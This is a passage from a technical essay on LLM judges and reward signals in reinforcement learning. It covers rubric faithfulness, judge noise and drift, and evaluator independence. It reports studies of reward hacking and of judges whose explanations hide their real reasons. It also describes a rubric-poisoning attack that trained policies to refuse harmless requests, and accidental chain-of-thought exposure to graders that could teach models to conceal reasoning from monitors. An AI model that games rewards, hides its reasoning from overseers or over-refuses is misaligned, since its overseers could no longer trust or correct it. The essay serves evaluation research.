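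The rubric also accounts for only part of the 76 per cent agreement, because a capable judge would agree with the reward model on many pairs without any rubric. As ARGO's training for population B went on, the rubrics matched the reward model more closely but became less explicit. Early ones contained strict caps, such as a maximum overall score of 3 for a response with invented references. Later ones gave percentage weights, including 20 per cent for accuracy. The final ones matched the reward model best but gave the least information about how it trades one quality against another, because they dropped most of these rules and left the weighing to the judge.

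Spotting a bias in a written rubric is only useful if a developer can remove it. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion and training on the edited rubric would produce a better policy.

A developer who trains directly on a rubric-guided judge avoids the translation problem, because the rubric is then the judge's instructions. The main question is then whether the judge follows them.

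### Whether judges follow their rubrics

Judges do best on single yes-or-no criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 2,458 cases, each with one criterion and either a research report or the record of a coding agent's work. Human annotators had decided whether the work met the criterion. A judge's score is the average of the share of met criteria it recognised and the share of unmet criteria it rejected, so guessing scores 50.

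| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.6 | 72.3 |

The best judges are about as reliable as people, even on coding records that average almost 50,000 tokens. Smaller models, which are cheaper to run during training, are clearly less reliable. Errors also accumulate over a rubric. If a judge is right about each criterion 94.7 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a whole ten-item rubric right 58 per cent of the time. With 89.4 per cent accuracy on each criterion, this falls to 33 per cent.

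Peng and colleagues found that judges made two main kinds of error, crediting work that met only part of a criterion and adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. The three strongest judges mostly made different mistakes, which overlapped by an average of 16 per cent on reports and 21 per cent on coding records. A person reading the rubric could not have predicted most of these errors, because they depended on the judge. Giving a judge four or five criteria at once, which saves money, lowered every tested judge's score on coding records, often by more than ten points. The researchers had also removed ambiguous criteria, about 6 per cent of the total, but a real rubric might still contain some.

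Judges seem less faithful when they have to combine the criteria themselves. For *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), Feuer, Tseng and colleagues asked four judges to compare responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. They tested how well the five scores predicted that verdict:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

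Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict, $f_{ij}$ the score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ its best-fitting weight, and $\varepsilon_i$ the part of the verdict that the scores leave unexplained. This part made up 26 per cent of the variation for GPT-4o-mini and 71 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, or about 90 per cent when the DeepSeek model did not reason first. Scores on most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, so the five scores carried little more information than one.

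These judges are old, and the prompt may have made the result look worse than it was. It instructed them to consider how much each criterion mattered for the question at hand. A judge that followed this instruction would weight the criteria differently for different questions, and a single formula would not account for the variation. But an auditor still couldn't reconstruct the verdict from the logged scores. A developer can avoid this problem by having the judge decide each criterion separately and using a program to combine the results, as in the chest-pain example.

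The numbering of a rubric's scale can affect a judge's scores even when the criteria stay the same. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scales in judges' rubrics, so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5. They then converted each score back with $6 - s$ and checked whether it matched the original. Judges do not always repeat their own scores, even with random sampling off, so the researchers also ran the original rubric twice. On a set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7 per cent of the time when the rubric was unchanged and 80.8 per cent of the time when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2 and 81.9 per cent. Reversal reduced agreement by more than two points beyond the judge's normal variation in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

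*PReMISE* (2026), a framework for checking rubrics, sensibly concludes that an audit should examine how the judge behaves when given the rubric, since the same model with a different rubric is a different evaluator. Changing the model while keeping the rubric also produces a different evaluator. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that switching the model could change a judge's leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points on a question-answering task, and that detailed prompts lowered it by 28.9 points, although accuracy seldom changed much.

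### How a reasonable edit can go wrong

The ease of editing a rubric is also a risk. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, built a program that gradually corrupts a judge's rubric. The program gives an editing model, DeepSeek-V3, real mistakes the judge made on a benchmark, along with correct verdicts from a second domain, the target, that are falsely labeled as mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 tries to revise the rubric to fix both, without being told that some of the mistakes are false. The program then keeps the rubrics that preserve accuracy on the benchmark while lowering it most on the target.

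In one test on harmlessness, the edits to the rubric raised the accuracy of the Qwen3-14B judge from 68.6 to 70.6 per cent on the benchmark but cut it from 82.6 to 54.7 per cent on the target. In blind comparisons, human readers tended to prefer the corrupted rubrics to the originals. One corrupted rubric treated not engaging with a request as the safest choice, which sounds prudent, but a policy trained on the resulting labels refused harmless requests. Across four comparisons on harmlessness, policies trained with a corrupted rubric beat those trained with the original only 24 to 42 per cent of the time.

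An honest editor is unlikely to do this much damage. When Ding and colleagues optimised a rubric for the benchmark alone, the judge's accuracy on the same target rose to 85 per cent. But their experiment shows that neither a careful reading nor a good benchmark score is enough to approve an edit. In the harmlessness test, requiring good results on a second benchmark did not reduce the drop of 27.9 points. The developer has to test the edited rubric on the kind of responses that the judge will grade in training.

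### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A judge's explanations would make a valuable audit trail if they gave the real causes of its verdicts. Researchers can test this by changing an irrelevant detail in the judge's input, seeing whether the verdict changes, and checking whether the explanation mentions that detail.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, with an invented date attached to each answer. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 per cent of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the second was labelled 1950, but only 42 per cent of the time when the labels were swapped. Gemini's choices shifted by 16 points. Similar tests used short stories and labels about who had written each text. The judges never mentioned a label in their explanations, and justified their choices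 by qualities such as clarity and completeness.

Longer reasoning does not necessarily solve this. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three judges label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, and in some conditions added a sentence about the consequences of the verdicts. Under the neutral prompt, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1 per cent of a set of subtly harmful responses unsafe. This fell to 23.3 per cent when the prompt said that high scores would put the graded model in front of millions of users. A keyword search of 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces found no mention of the consequences. The 9.8-point drop was the largest of 72 measured shifts, and many were small. But when the prompt said that low scores would trigger retraining, all three judges flagged 6 to 7 percentage points fewer of the same responses. A live judge's scores do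 shape the training of the model it grades, so a developer who explains this in the prompt may make the judge more lenient.

Asking a judge to apply named criteria can make its explanations less honest. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Tapwal, Kumar and Maple padded one of two summaries with redundant text and counted how often the explanation presented the padding as a strength. With a simple prompt, 30 to 55 per cent of explanations did so, depending on the judge. When the prompt named accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the share rose to 48 to 70 per cent. A criterion like completeness may make a preference for length easier to justify.

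In a third procedure, which did better, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, and the researchers locked those notes before it gave any scores. Explanations then favoured the padding only 15 to 26 per cent of the time. The judges had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so it is uncertain how much the method would help a stronger judge.

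Other researchers train judges to give better reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons match people's, so a correct verdict with poorly matching reasons gets little reward. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, train judges to prefer the sounder of two justifications for the same correct verdict. This raised the share of verdicts that stayed correct when the order of the responses was swapped by up to 14.8 percentage points. Such training can make judges more accurate, but a judge can learn to write the reasons that people would give and still decide on other grounds.

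### Using a reward log

A log of verdicts is still useful when the explanations are unreliable. The simplest check is for contradictions. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* includes a prompt that asks a second model whether a judge's explanation supports its verdict on a criterion. This check should catch a judge that marks a criterion as met while describing something as missing, but it would not catch GPT-4o's preference for recent dates, because those explanations did support the verdicts.

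Auditors can avoid relying on the judge's explanations by grading a sample again with stronger judges. The Scale AI researchers detected reward hacking this way. They could see which criteria the policy was exploiting because the judge had given a separate verdict on each. With a scalar reward model, they could have compared only overall scores. Being able to identify the exploited criteria is the most solid advantage of a rubric in an audit, and it depends on the judge deciding each criterion separately.

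An auditor can also change one irrelevant detail in logged inputs and score them again, as the experiments with false labels did. This works equally well for both designs. A run of 1,000 updates with 4,096 responses each produces about 4 million rewards, so any such check has to use a sample.

### Graders that saw the policy's private reasoning

A judge can pass all of these checks and still do harm if the training program sends it the wrong text. Reasoning models write a private chain of thought before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of planned misbehaviour. If an evaluator sees this reasoning, training may favour thoughts that look good and teach the policy to leave out incriminating ones. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from the evaluator.

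In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally given some of its graders, which were LLM judges, transcripts that included the policy's chain of thought during parts of the training of several recent models. These models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the recorded attempts. OpenAI discovered the problem when it built an automatic system to detect such exposure and ran it on past training runs. The main outside assessment is *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw a draft of OpenAI's report.

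OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well monitors could read the models' intentions stayed roughly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the news had raised, but described a kind of damage these tests would miss. If the policy mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the penalty would apply to about 15 in every million attempts overall. That is too few to show up in average scores, but the policy might still learn to stop mentioning that desire. The reviewer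 estimated a roughly 3 per cent chance that the training had suppressed signs of this sort. The reviewer also noted that OpenAI's case rests partly on evidence it did not share, and would not convince a reader who distrusted the company.

Anthropic had made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to graders in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed less than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's samples near the end of its training. Opus 4's chain of thought was also exposed, seemingly because of confusion over whether Anthropic wanted to avoid this at all. The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its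 models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI's later disclosure contradicted this, but outsiders could not see what the graders received.

According to Redwood Research, someone who read 100 random inputs to Anthropic's reward functions would probably have caught the larger error if they knew to look for it. If 8 per cent of inputs contain private reasoning, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include an example. At OpenAI's 1.5 per cent, the chance is 78 per cent. At 0.01 per cent, the chance is 1 per cent, and an auditor would need to read about 30,000 inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an example.

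To catch rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test in which a program changes only the chain of thought in a recorded attempt and checks whether the reward changes. This is easier with a deterministic score, because any change beyond rounding shows that the chain of thought affected the reward. With a judge that samples its words, the program has to look for a change larger than the judge's usual variation.

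The information given to an evaluator can also make its scores less accurate. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that process both images and text. The judges rejected wrong answers 13.8 percentage points less often when they were given a plausible chain of thought with the answer than when they were given the answer alone. Qwen-AgentWorld's developers hid the policy's reasoning from their judge for a similar reason.

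This kind of mistake can happen regardless of the judge's weights or rubric. A frozen scalar reward model would also have scored the private reasoning if the training program had included it in the input, and inspecting the network could not have revealed the mistake. An auditor therefore needs the exact text that the evaluator received for each reward. If the log keeps only the policy's final answer and the score, an auditor cannot use it to detect an accident like OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

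## Reward signals that change during training, and those that cannot

An auditor can check an evaluator's past score by resubmitting the exact text it received and comparing the two scores. They will match only if the evaluator is *stable*, meaning that it gives the same input the same score from the first test to the end of training. A scalar reward model with fixed weights is very nearly stable. An LLM judge may not be, because it picks its words partly at random, numerical rounding can vary between requests, the provider may change or withdraw the model, or someone may edit the prompt or rubric.

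### Scores that differ from run to run

Randomness in a judge's word choice is enough to reverse many close verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. When the judges scored responses individually from 1 to 10, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so more varied pairs would probably produce fewer reversals. But close calls are also common in GRPO, where all the responses in a group come from one policy answering one prompt.

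*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports a test in which a judge scored eight attempts at reading each of 39 tables, three times over. Eight is a typical group size for GRPO. All three scores matched for 68.6 per cent of the attempts, though the largest gap was 25 points. The top-scoring attempts were the same all three times for only 16 of the 39 tables. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a conversation benchmark, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment in all three runs 61.3 per cent of the time.

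In Yagubyan's tests, turning off randomness, so that the judge always picks the most likely next word, cut the reversals to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the remaining reversals may be due to the order of the two responses, which Yagubyan shuffled between trials. Another cause, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, is how busy the server is. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 instead of 0.1, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers, so the same request can get a slightly different result when the server is busier.

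When two words are almost equally likely, slight differences can change which one a model writes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64, so the model wrote a different word, and everything after it could then differ as well. The researchers ran several models with randomness turned off, varying only the type and number of graphics processors and the batch size. Across the 12 set-ups, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Using 32 bits per number instead of 16 eliminated the variation.

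These models were solving problems rather than grading, but a judge that reasons before it scores produces text the same way. Scalar reward models and direct-scoring judges are less vulnerable because, although rounding can shift their scores a little, they write no reasoning in which a small difference could grow.

Developers who run their own judge can remove this variation too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. One test produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode, but every test produced only one in deterministic mode. A judge can still sample its words in this mode, because fixing the starting value of the random number generator makes it repeat the same choices. Deterministic mode caused an average slowdown of 34 per cent.

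### Hosted judges that change

A hosted judge can change even if the developer does nothing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls it *version drift* when a provider changes how it delivers a model but keeps the model's name, and *product drift* when the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for such changes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which covered 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve their models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the model's probabilities for various tokens as the start of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in their averages, a test that can detect a single step of extra training. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Endpoints at one host,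 Fireworks, changed 2.2 times a year on average, which implies about a one-in-six chance that a given endpoint would change during a month-long training run.

A changed reply to "x" may come from new software rather than new weights, and it doesn't show whether any grades would change. Even so, it means that choosing a judge with public weights is not enough to keep the judge fixed. The developer also has to run the judge or verify what the host is running.

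A model's behaviour may change even when its dated version name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on how evaluators influence an agent's preferences, run with the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The measured influence averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The researchers conclude that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. This is a single case, however, and a fault in the experiment could also produce exact zeros in every run.

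Announced upgrades can shift scores a great deal. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges grade 2,377 student essays. The judges included five pairs of an older and a newer model from the same company. The two models differed in severity in every pair, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through the study and never graded the English essays.

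GRPO would cancel a uniform shift of this kind unless the switch came partway through scoring a group. If the old version scores four of eight equally good answers and the harsher new version scores the rest, the first four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, only because of when they were scored. A new version may also rank responses differently. Sunkavalli found that agreement with human graders changed noticeably in four of the five pairs, but uniform shifts also affect that measure, so the rankings may have changed less than those results suggest.

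When Yagubyan reworded the judges' instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Changes to the prompt are the easiest to prevent, because a developer can freeze the prompt along with the weights.

A developer who runs the judge can therefore prevent most of this instability, though repeatable reasoning comes at the price of slower grading.

### How GRPO magnifies small errors

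Suppose a policy writes eight equally good answers, each worth a 7, and answers 2 and 5 end with a summary. An LLM judge scores all eight with random errors of the size Yagubyan measured, a standard deviation of 0.6. A scalar reward model has no random error, but it overrates answers that end with a summary by 0.01.

| Answer | Judge's score | Advantage | Reward model's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
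| 1 | 7.0 | 0 | 7.00 | −0.58 |
| 2 (summary) | 6.7 | −0.5 | 7.01 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 8.2 | +2 | 7.00 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 6.7 | −0.5 | 7.00 | −0.58 |
| 5 (summary) | 6.1 | −1.5 | 7.01 | +1.73 |
| 6 | 7.6 | +1 | 7.00 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 0 | 7.00 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 6.7 | −0.5 | 7.00 | −0.58 |

The judge's errors produce the same advantages as the scores in the first worked example, which ran from 2 to 9. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a little noise look the same as large differences in quality. The reward model's bias is 60 times smaller than the judge's typical error, but it produces advantages of a similar size.

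Averaging repeated grades does not solve this. With 100 grades per answer, the judge's typical error falls to 0.06, but the advantages stay just as large. Averaging does help when the answers differ in quality. If their true quality also has a standard deviation of 0.6, noise makes up half of the variance in single scores, and averaging 100 grades cuts that share to 1 per cent.

Some recent training runs leave out the division, which makes the update proportional to the score differences. Answer 3 would then have an advantage of 1.2, and the answers with summaries would have an advantage of only 0.0075. This almost removes the effect of the reward model's small bias but does not reduce the effect of the judge's noise.

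The two errors also build up differently. If the judge grades the same answers again, its errors will probably favour different ones, whereas the reward model will favour answers 2 and 5 every time. Suppose that at each update, noise moves the policy one unit towards or away from summaries at random, while bias moves it a tenth of a unit towards them. After $N$ updates, the noise has typically moved the policy by about $\sqrt{N}$ units and the bias by $0.1N$. The two are equal at 100 updates, but after 1,000 the noise accounts for about 32 units and the bias for 100.

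This calculation assumes independent random errors and a constant strength for each push, which real training won't match exactly. But it shows why a weak, consistent error can do more damage than a strong random one. Noise also partly cancels within each update, since a batch can contain thousands of responses. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, illustrates how much steadier averages are than single grades. GPT-4o mini graded 200 items per task ten times, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

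However, a judge's randomness does not protect against reward hacking. If a judge accepts a particular flaw six times out of ten, the flaw still raises the average reward, and the policy can learn to exploit it. Sunkavalli found that repeated grading made judges' scores consistent without making them as accurate as a second trained human grader. A judge's scores can therefore be noisy and also have the kind of bias that a scalar reward model has.

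A repeatable score improves safety mainly by making testing easier, because testers can learn how an output is scored from one query instead of the many a noisy judge would require.

### Staleness and direct scoring

A frozen reward model can become stale as the policy's responses change, so Lee and colleagues tried querying a judge directly during training instead of distilling its verdicts into a reward model. In their summarisation test, both methods used verdicts from the same small model. People preferred the directly judged policy's summaries to the starting model's 74 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the policy trained with the distilled reward model. In side-by-side comparisons of the two trained policies, people preferred the directly judged policy's summaries 60 per cent of the time.

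For helpfulness in conversation, Lee and colleagues reported that direct judging led to a 66 per cent win rate over the starting model, compared with 63 per cent for the distilled reward model. That comparison is less clean, because the reward model had learned from a much larger judge than the small one used directly.

Lee and colleagues thought direct judging might have helped both by avoiding staleness and by skipping distillation, which can lose information. They did not test these explanations separately, which they could have done by adding a policy and retraining its reward model on the policy's latest responses. Their experiments, published in 2024, also used Google's PaLM 2 models, which are far weaker than the judges of 2026. The results support direct judging as a way to train a better policy, but they provide little evidence about how often a judge needs to change to prevent reward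 hacking.

### Rubrics that change with the policy

A fixed rubric can become stale too, even if the judge is a capable general model. As the policy improves, more of its responses may meet every criterion, so the judge can no longer distinguish between them. The remedy is to write harder or more specific criteria, which takes much less work than retraining a network.

Chen and colleagues, whose policy writes its own rubrics, train it to do so on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from groups that the old rubric barely separated. They reward a new rubric by

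$$S = \text{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\; 0.05)},\; -1,\; 1\right)$$

Here $m_{\text{old}}$ is the gap between the two scores under the old rubric, and $m$ is the gap under the new one, which is positive if the same response still scores higher. The clip function keeps the result between −1 and 1. If the old scores were 0.80 and 0.78, a new rubric under which the judge scores the pair 0.80 and 0.70 receives the full reward of 1, and one that reverses those scores receives −1.

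This assumes the old order was right, even though the scores were almost equal. If the response that scored 0.78 was better, training teaches the rubric writer to make the mistake larger. When the old scores are exactly equal, a fixed rule decides which response counts as better. No human label or answer key corrects these choices.

The method still did well on benchmarks. After 500 updates, the policy averaged 73.0 across eight tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge. Policies trained with fixed rubrics averaged 70.1 with rubrics from the untrained policy model and 71.0 with rubrics from GPT-4.1. A policy trained with a scalar reward model from Skywork averaged 63.5, mostly because of low scores on two reasoning tests. The experiment does not show whether that reward model had become stale, the policy had hacked it, or the model was unsuited to those tasks.

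The changing rubrics also don't account for all of the improvement. The training program normally skips groups whose scores are nearly equal, where GRPO magnifies small errors most. When Chen and colleagues kept the changing rubrics but let the policy learn from every group, the average fell to 70.8, slightly below the result with GPT-4.1's fixed rubrics. Much of the improvement therefore depended on skipping unreliable comparisons, which a developer could also do with a frozen evaluator.

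Each new rubric also creates a new evaluator that needs testing. Chen and colleagues tested the trained rubric writer on two benchmarks for judges, where it beat the earlier fixed-schedule scheme. But these were average scores, so a new rubric could do well on both benchmarks and still contain a loophole that the policy learns to exploit.

### Retraining evaluators, and judges outside the loop

Retraining the evaluator can repair more than a new rubric can, but only if the new training data, such as human corrections, contains better information than the evaluator already has. If the evaluator labels its own training data, retraining may reinforce its mistakes.

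In one version of Kong and colleagues' chemistry method, the evaluator changes between phases but stays frozen within each one. After each phase, the improved model becomes the new evaluator, and a new copy learns the reverse task. The researchers expect a better model to be a more reliable evaluator. Known molecules tie each phase to real data, an advantage that a judge of essays or medical advice does not have.

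The closest measurements of what happens when an evaluator learns from its own labels come from robotics and driving. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies training that proceeds in generations. In each generation, a policy produces new examples, an evaluator picks the good ones, and the policy trains on them. An evaluator also decides whether the new policy should replace the old one. The researchers added a *sealed judge*, whose data and settings stay hidden from the training process. They compared the improvement the training evaluator reported with the improvement the sealed judge measured.

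In a driving simulation, the training evaluator was a network that predicted driving scores between 0 and 1. The researchers retrained it in every generation, either on true scores from the simulator's rules or on its own preferences. The sealed judge used the simulator's rules in a city absent from the training data. In the first generation, the evaluator retrained on true scores overstated the improvement by 0.045, and the one retrained on its own preferences overstated it by 0.095. The evaluator retrained on its own preferences accepted a worse policy in all three of its runs, while the one retrained on true scores never accepted a worse policy.

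The results were more mixed with a simulated robot arm, where an evaluator retrained on its own labels decided whether the arm had put an object in a basket. In one generation, it accepted 65 of 196 failures as successes, apparently because an object held at the basket's edge looked like a success. In another run, it retrained on examples that contained no failures and then could not recognise the next policy's failures. But freezing the evaluator before training began would have changed only 7 of 114 decisions, and every run would have kept the same policies.

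An accurate evaluator was not enough either. In some of the driving runs, policies improved on the images used for training and evaluation but got worse in the new city. Even with the true scores for the familiar images, the acceptance test would have kept 8 of 15 such policies. Their improvement on those images was real, so there was no evaluator error to correct, but it did not carry over to new conditions.

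To solve this, Huang and colleagues used the sealed judge to select which policies to keep. It compares the old and new policies under a series of fresh conditions, and accepts the new one only once a confidence interval for the improvement lies entirely above zero. On 76 pairs of policies with known differences, this test accepted 11 of 12 real improvements, none of the 59 losses and none of the 5 nearly equal pairs. The ordinary evaluator could also be too strict. In driving runs designed to produce improvement, it accepted only one of 11 real first-step gains, while the sealed judge accepted all 11.

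Freezing the sealed judge keeps the standard for accepting a policy fixed, even if the evaluator used in training changes. The sealed judge never supplies a reward, so the policy cannot learn from its scores directly. But if developers reuse the same sealed test for many generations, they may gradually select policies that happen to suit its weaknesses. Huang and colleagues limit this risk by using fresh conditions in each generation of the robot-arm runs.

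The method is harder to apply to open-ended language tasks. The driving and robot simulations could calculate true success from rules, but no such rules exist for judging an essay. When Huang and colleagues tried off-the-shelf vision-language models and a robot reward model as judges of the robot arm, none matched the true results as often as the evaluator trained in the loop. A chatbot developer would probably need people to make the sealed judgments, at least on a sample. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models trained under a learned judge stopped improving within a few rounds, while training judged by running code or tests was more reliable.

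### Updating in tested versions

A developer can keep the evaluator stable and still train it on new data by updating it in numbered versions. Each version is frozen, and it supplies rewards only after passing a set of tests. Training then continues with that version until the next one passes.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on a permanent set of cases and a fresh set. The permanent set reveals old mistakes that have returned, and the fresh one covers new conditions. For an evaluator, the fresh set should include the policy's latest responses. *RADE* also suggests a simple measure of how much a system has changed between versions:

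$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ could be the verdict of version $t$ on response $x$. If the new version changes its verdict on 40 of 1,000 stored responses, $D$ is 0.04. $D$ does not measure whether the new verdicts are better, but the comparison identifies 40 responses for people to inspect. For a judge that samples its output, the developer should first measure how many verdicts change when the same version runs twice. If 30 change, an update that changes 40 may have altered the judge very little.

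A single average can hide important changes. In a small study of successive Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database and login code mostly stayed reliable, but tasks requiring structured data failed more often after some upgrades. An evaluator's developer would also want separate results for medical advice, refusals, invented facts and other areas where mistakes matter.

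Small test sets can detect large shifts. In Sunkavalli's study, regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes in severity, while the smallest change would have required about 100. For a hosted judge, the "x" test of Chauvin and colleagues can flag possible changes between full tests. Running it hourly would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But the test requires the provider to return token probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, returned them.

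The main burden of updating an evaluator during training is repeating the tests that need people or a lot of computing power. If a developer updates the evaluator every 200 steps in a run of 1,000, the run uses five versions and needs five rounds of testing. Training has to pause during each round or continue with an evaluator that is becoming stale. Updating less often leaves more time for careful testing but also gives the policy longer to find and exploit a flaw.

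Updates also make the training record harder to interpret. A jump in the average reward may mean that the policy improved or that the new evaluator gives higher scores. To tell which, the developer can have both versions score the same sample of responses at each change, which requires access to the old version. The provider of a hosted judge may already have withdrawn it, but a developer who holds the weights only has to store them, and can also return to the old version if the new one proves worse.

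Finally, the log has to record which version produced each reward. *Auditing a Moving Target* points out that nothing in an audit result shows that it is out of date. A test report for version 3 reads the same after version 4 starts supplying the rewards.

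## Independence from the model being trained

A frozen evaluator can still make the same mistakes as the policy, because its independence depends on how closely the two are related. A frozen copy of the policy, for example, starts out with all of the policy's misconceptions.

| Relation to the policy | What the two have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | One network does both jobs | The self-grading policy in *DeepSeek-V4* |
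| Shared ancestry | Different weights, but the same base model or model family | The frozen copy that Kong and colleagues used for chemistry |
| Unrelated | Different base models from different developers | A Llama-based reward model that scores a Qwen policy |

A scalar reward model built on the policy's base model is not fully independent of the policy, because it keeps some of the base model's preferences. Even unrelated models may have trained on much of the same text, so they can still make some of the same mistakes.

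### One network as policy and judge

In *self-rewarding* training, a model learns from its own judgments of its answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used a simple version with Qwen3-4B and grade-school math problems. The model wrote four answers to each question and then, without seeing the right answer, judged whether each one was correct. The training program paired an answer the model accepted with one it rejected, and adjusted the weights to make the accepted one more likely.

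A model that judges its own responses needs no human labels, and its judging may improve along with its responses. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its combined network scores robustly with only a small set of human annotations. But learning to judge could interfere with learning to respond, and the model may approve its own mistakes.

Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, studied the interference in isolation. They fixed the original weights of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and trained only an adapter, a set of added weights about 1 per cent the size of the model. Rewards came from running the programs against tests, so the model could not raise its reward by rating its own programs highly. In one run, the adapter learned only from these rewards, using GRPO. In the other, the same adapter also learned to pick the better of two programs and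 to repair programs that had failed.

After five rounds, the adapter with several jobs had moved the model about 34 times as far from its original behaviour as the GRPO run had, measured by KL divergence. Its programs shrank from an average of 185 tokens to 95, and to 86 after a sixth round, while those from the GRPO run stayed near 180. It passed more tests on the training problems as training went on, but its success rate on HumanEval, a separate benchmark of 164 coding problems, fell from 79.6 per cent before training to 77.1 per cent after five rounds. The GRPO run improved briefly on HumanEval but was back at 79.6 per cent after five rounds.

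The loss of coding skill was about four problems in a single run, and Batjargal and Tomuro do not claim that it is statistically significant. The drift and the shrinking programs are clearer, but judging may not be the main cause. Repair had 20 times the weight of judging in the extra training, which also meant more updates. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest giving the evaluator its own adapter on the same base model. The evaluator would then no longer share trained weights with the model being trained, though both would still come from the same base model.

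Zhou trained a model using its own verdicts as the reward. The share of test answers that the model accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same algorithm and data, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy did not widen.

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is

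$$\text{gap} = (1 - a)\,f - a\,m$$

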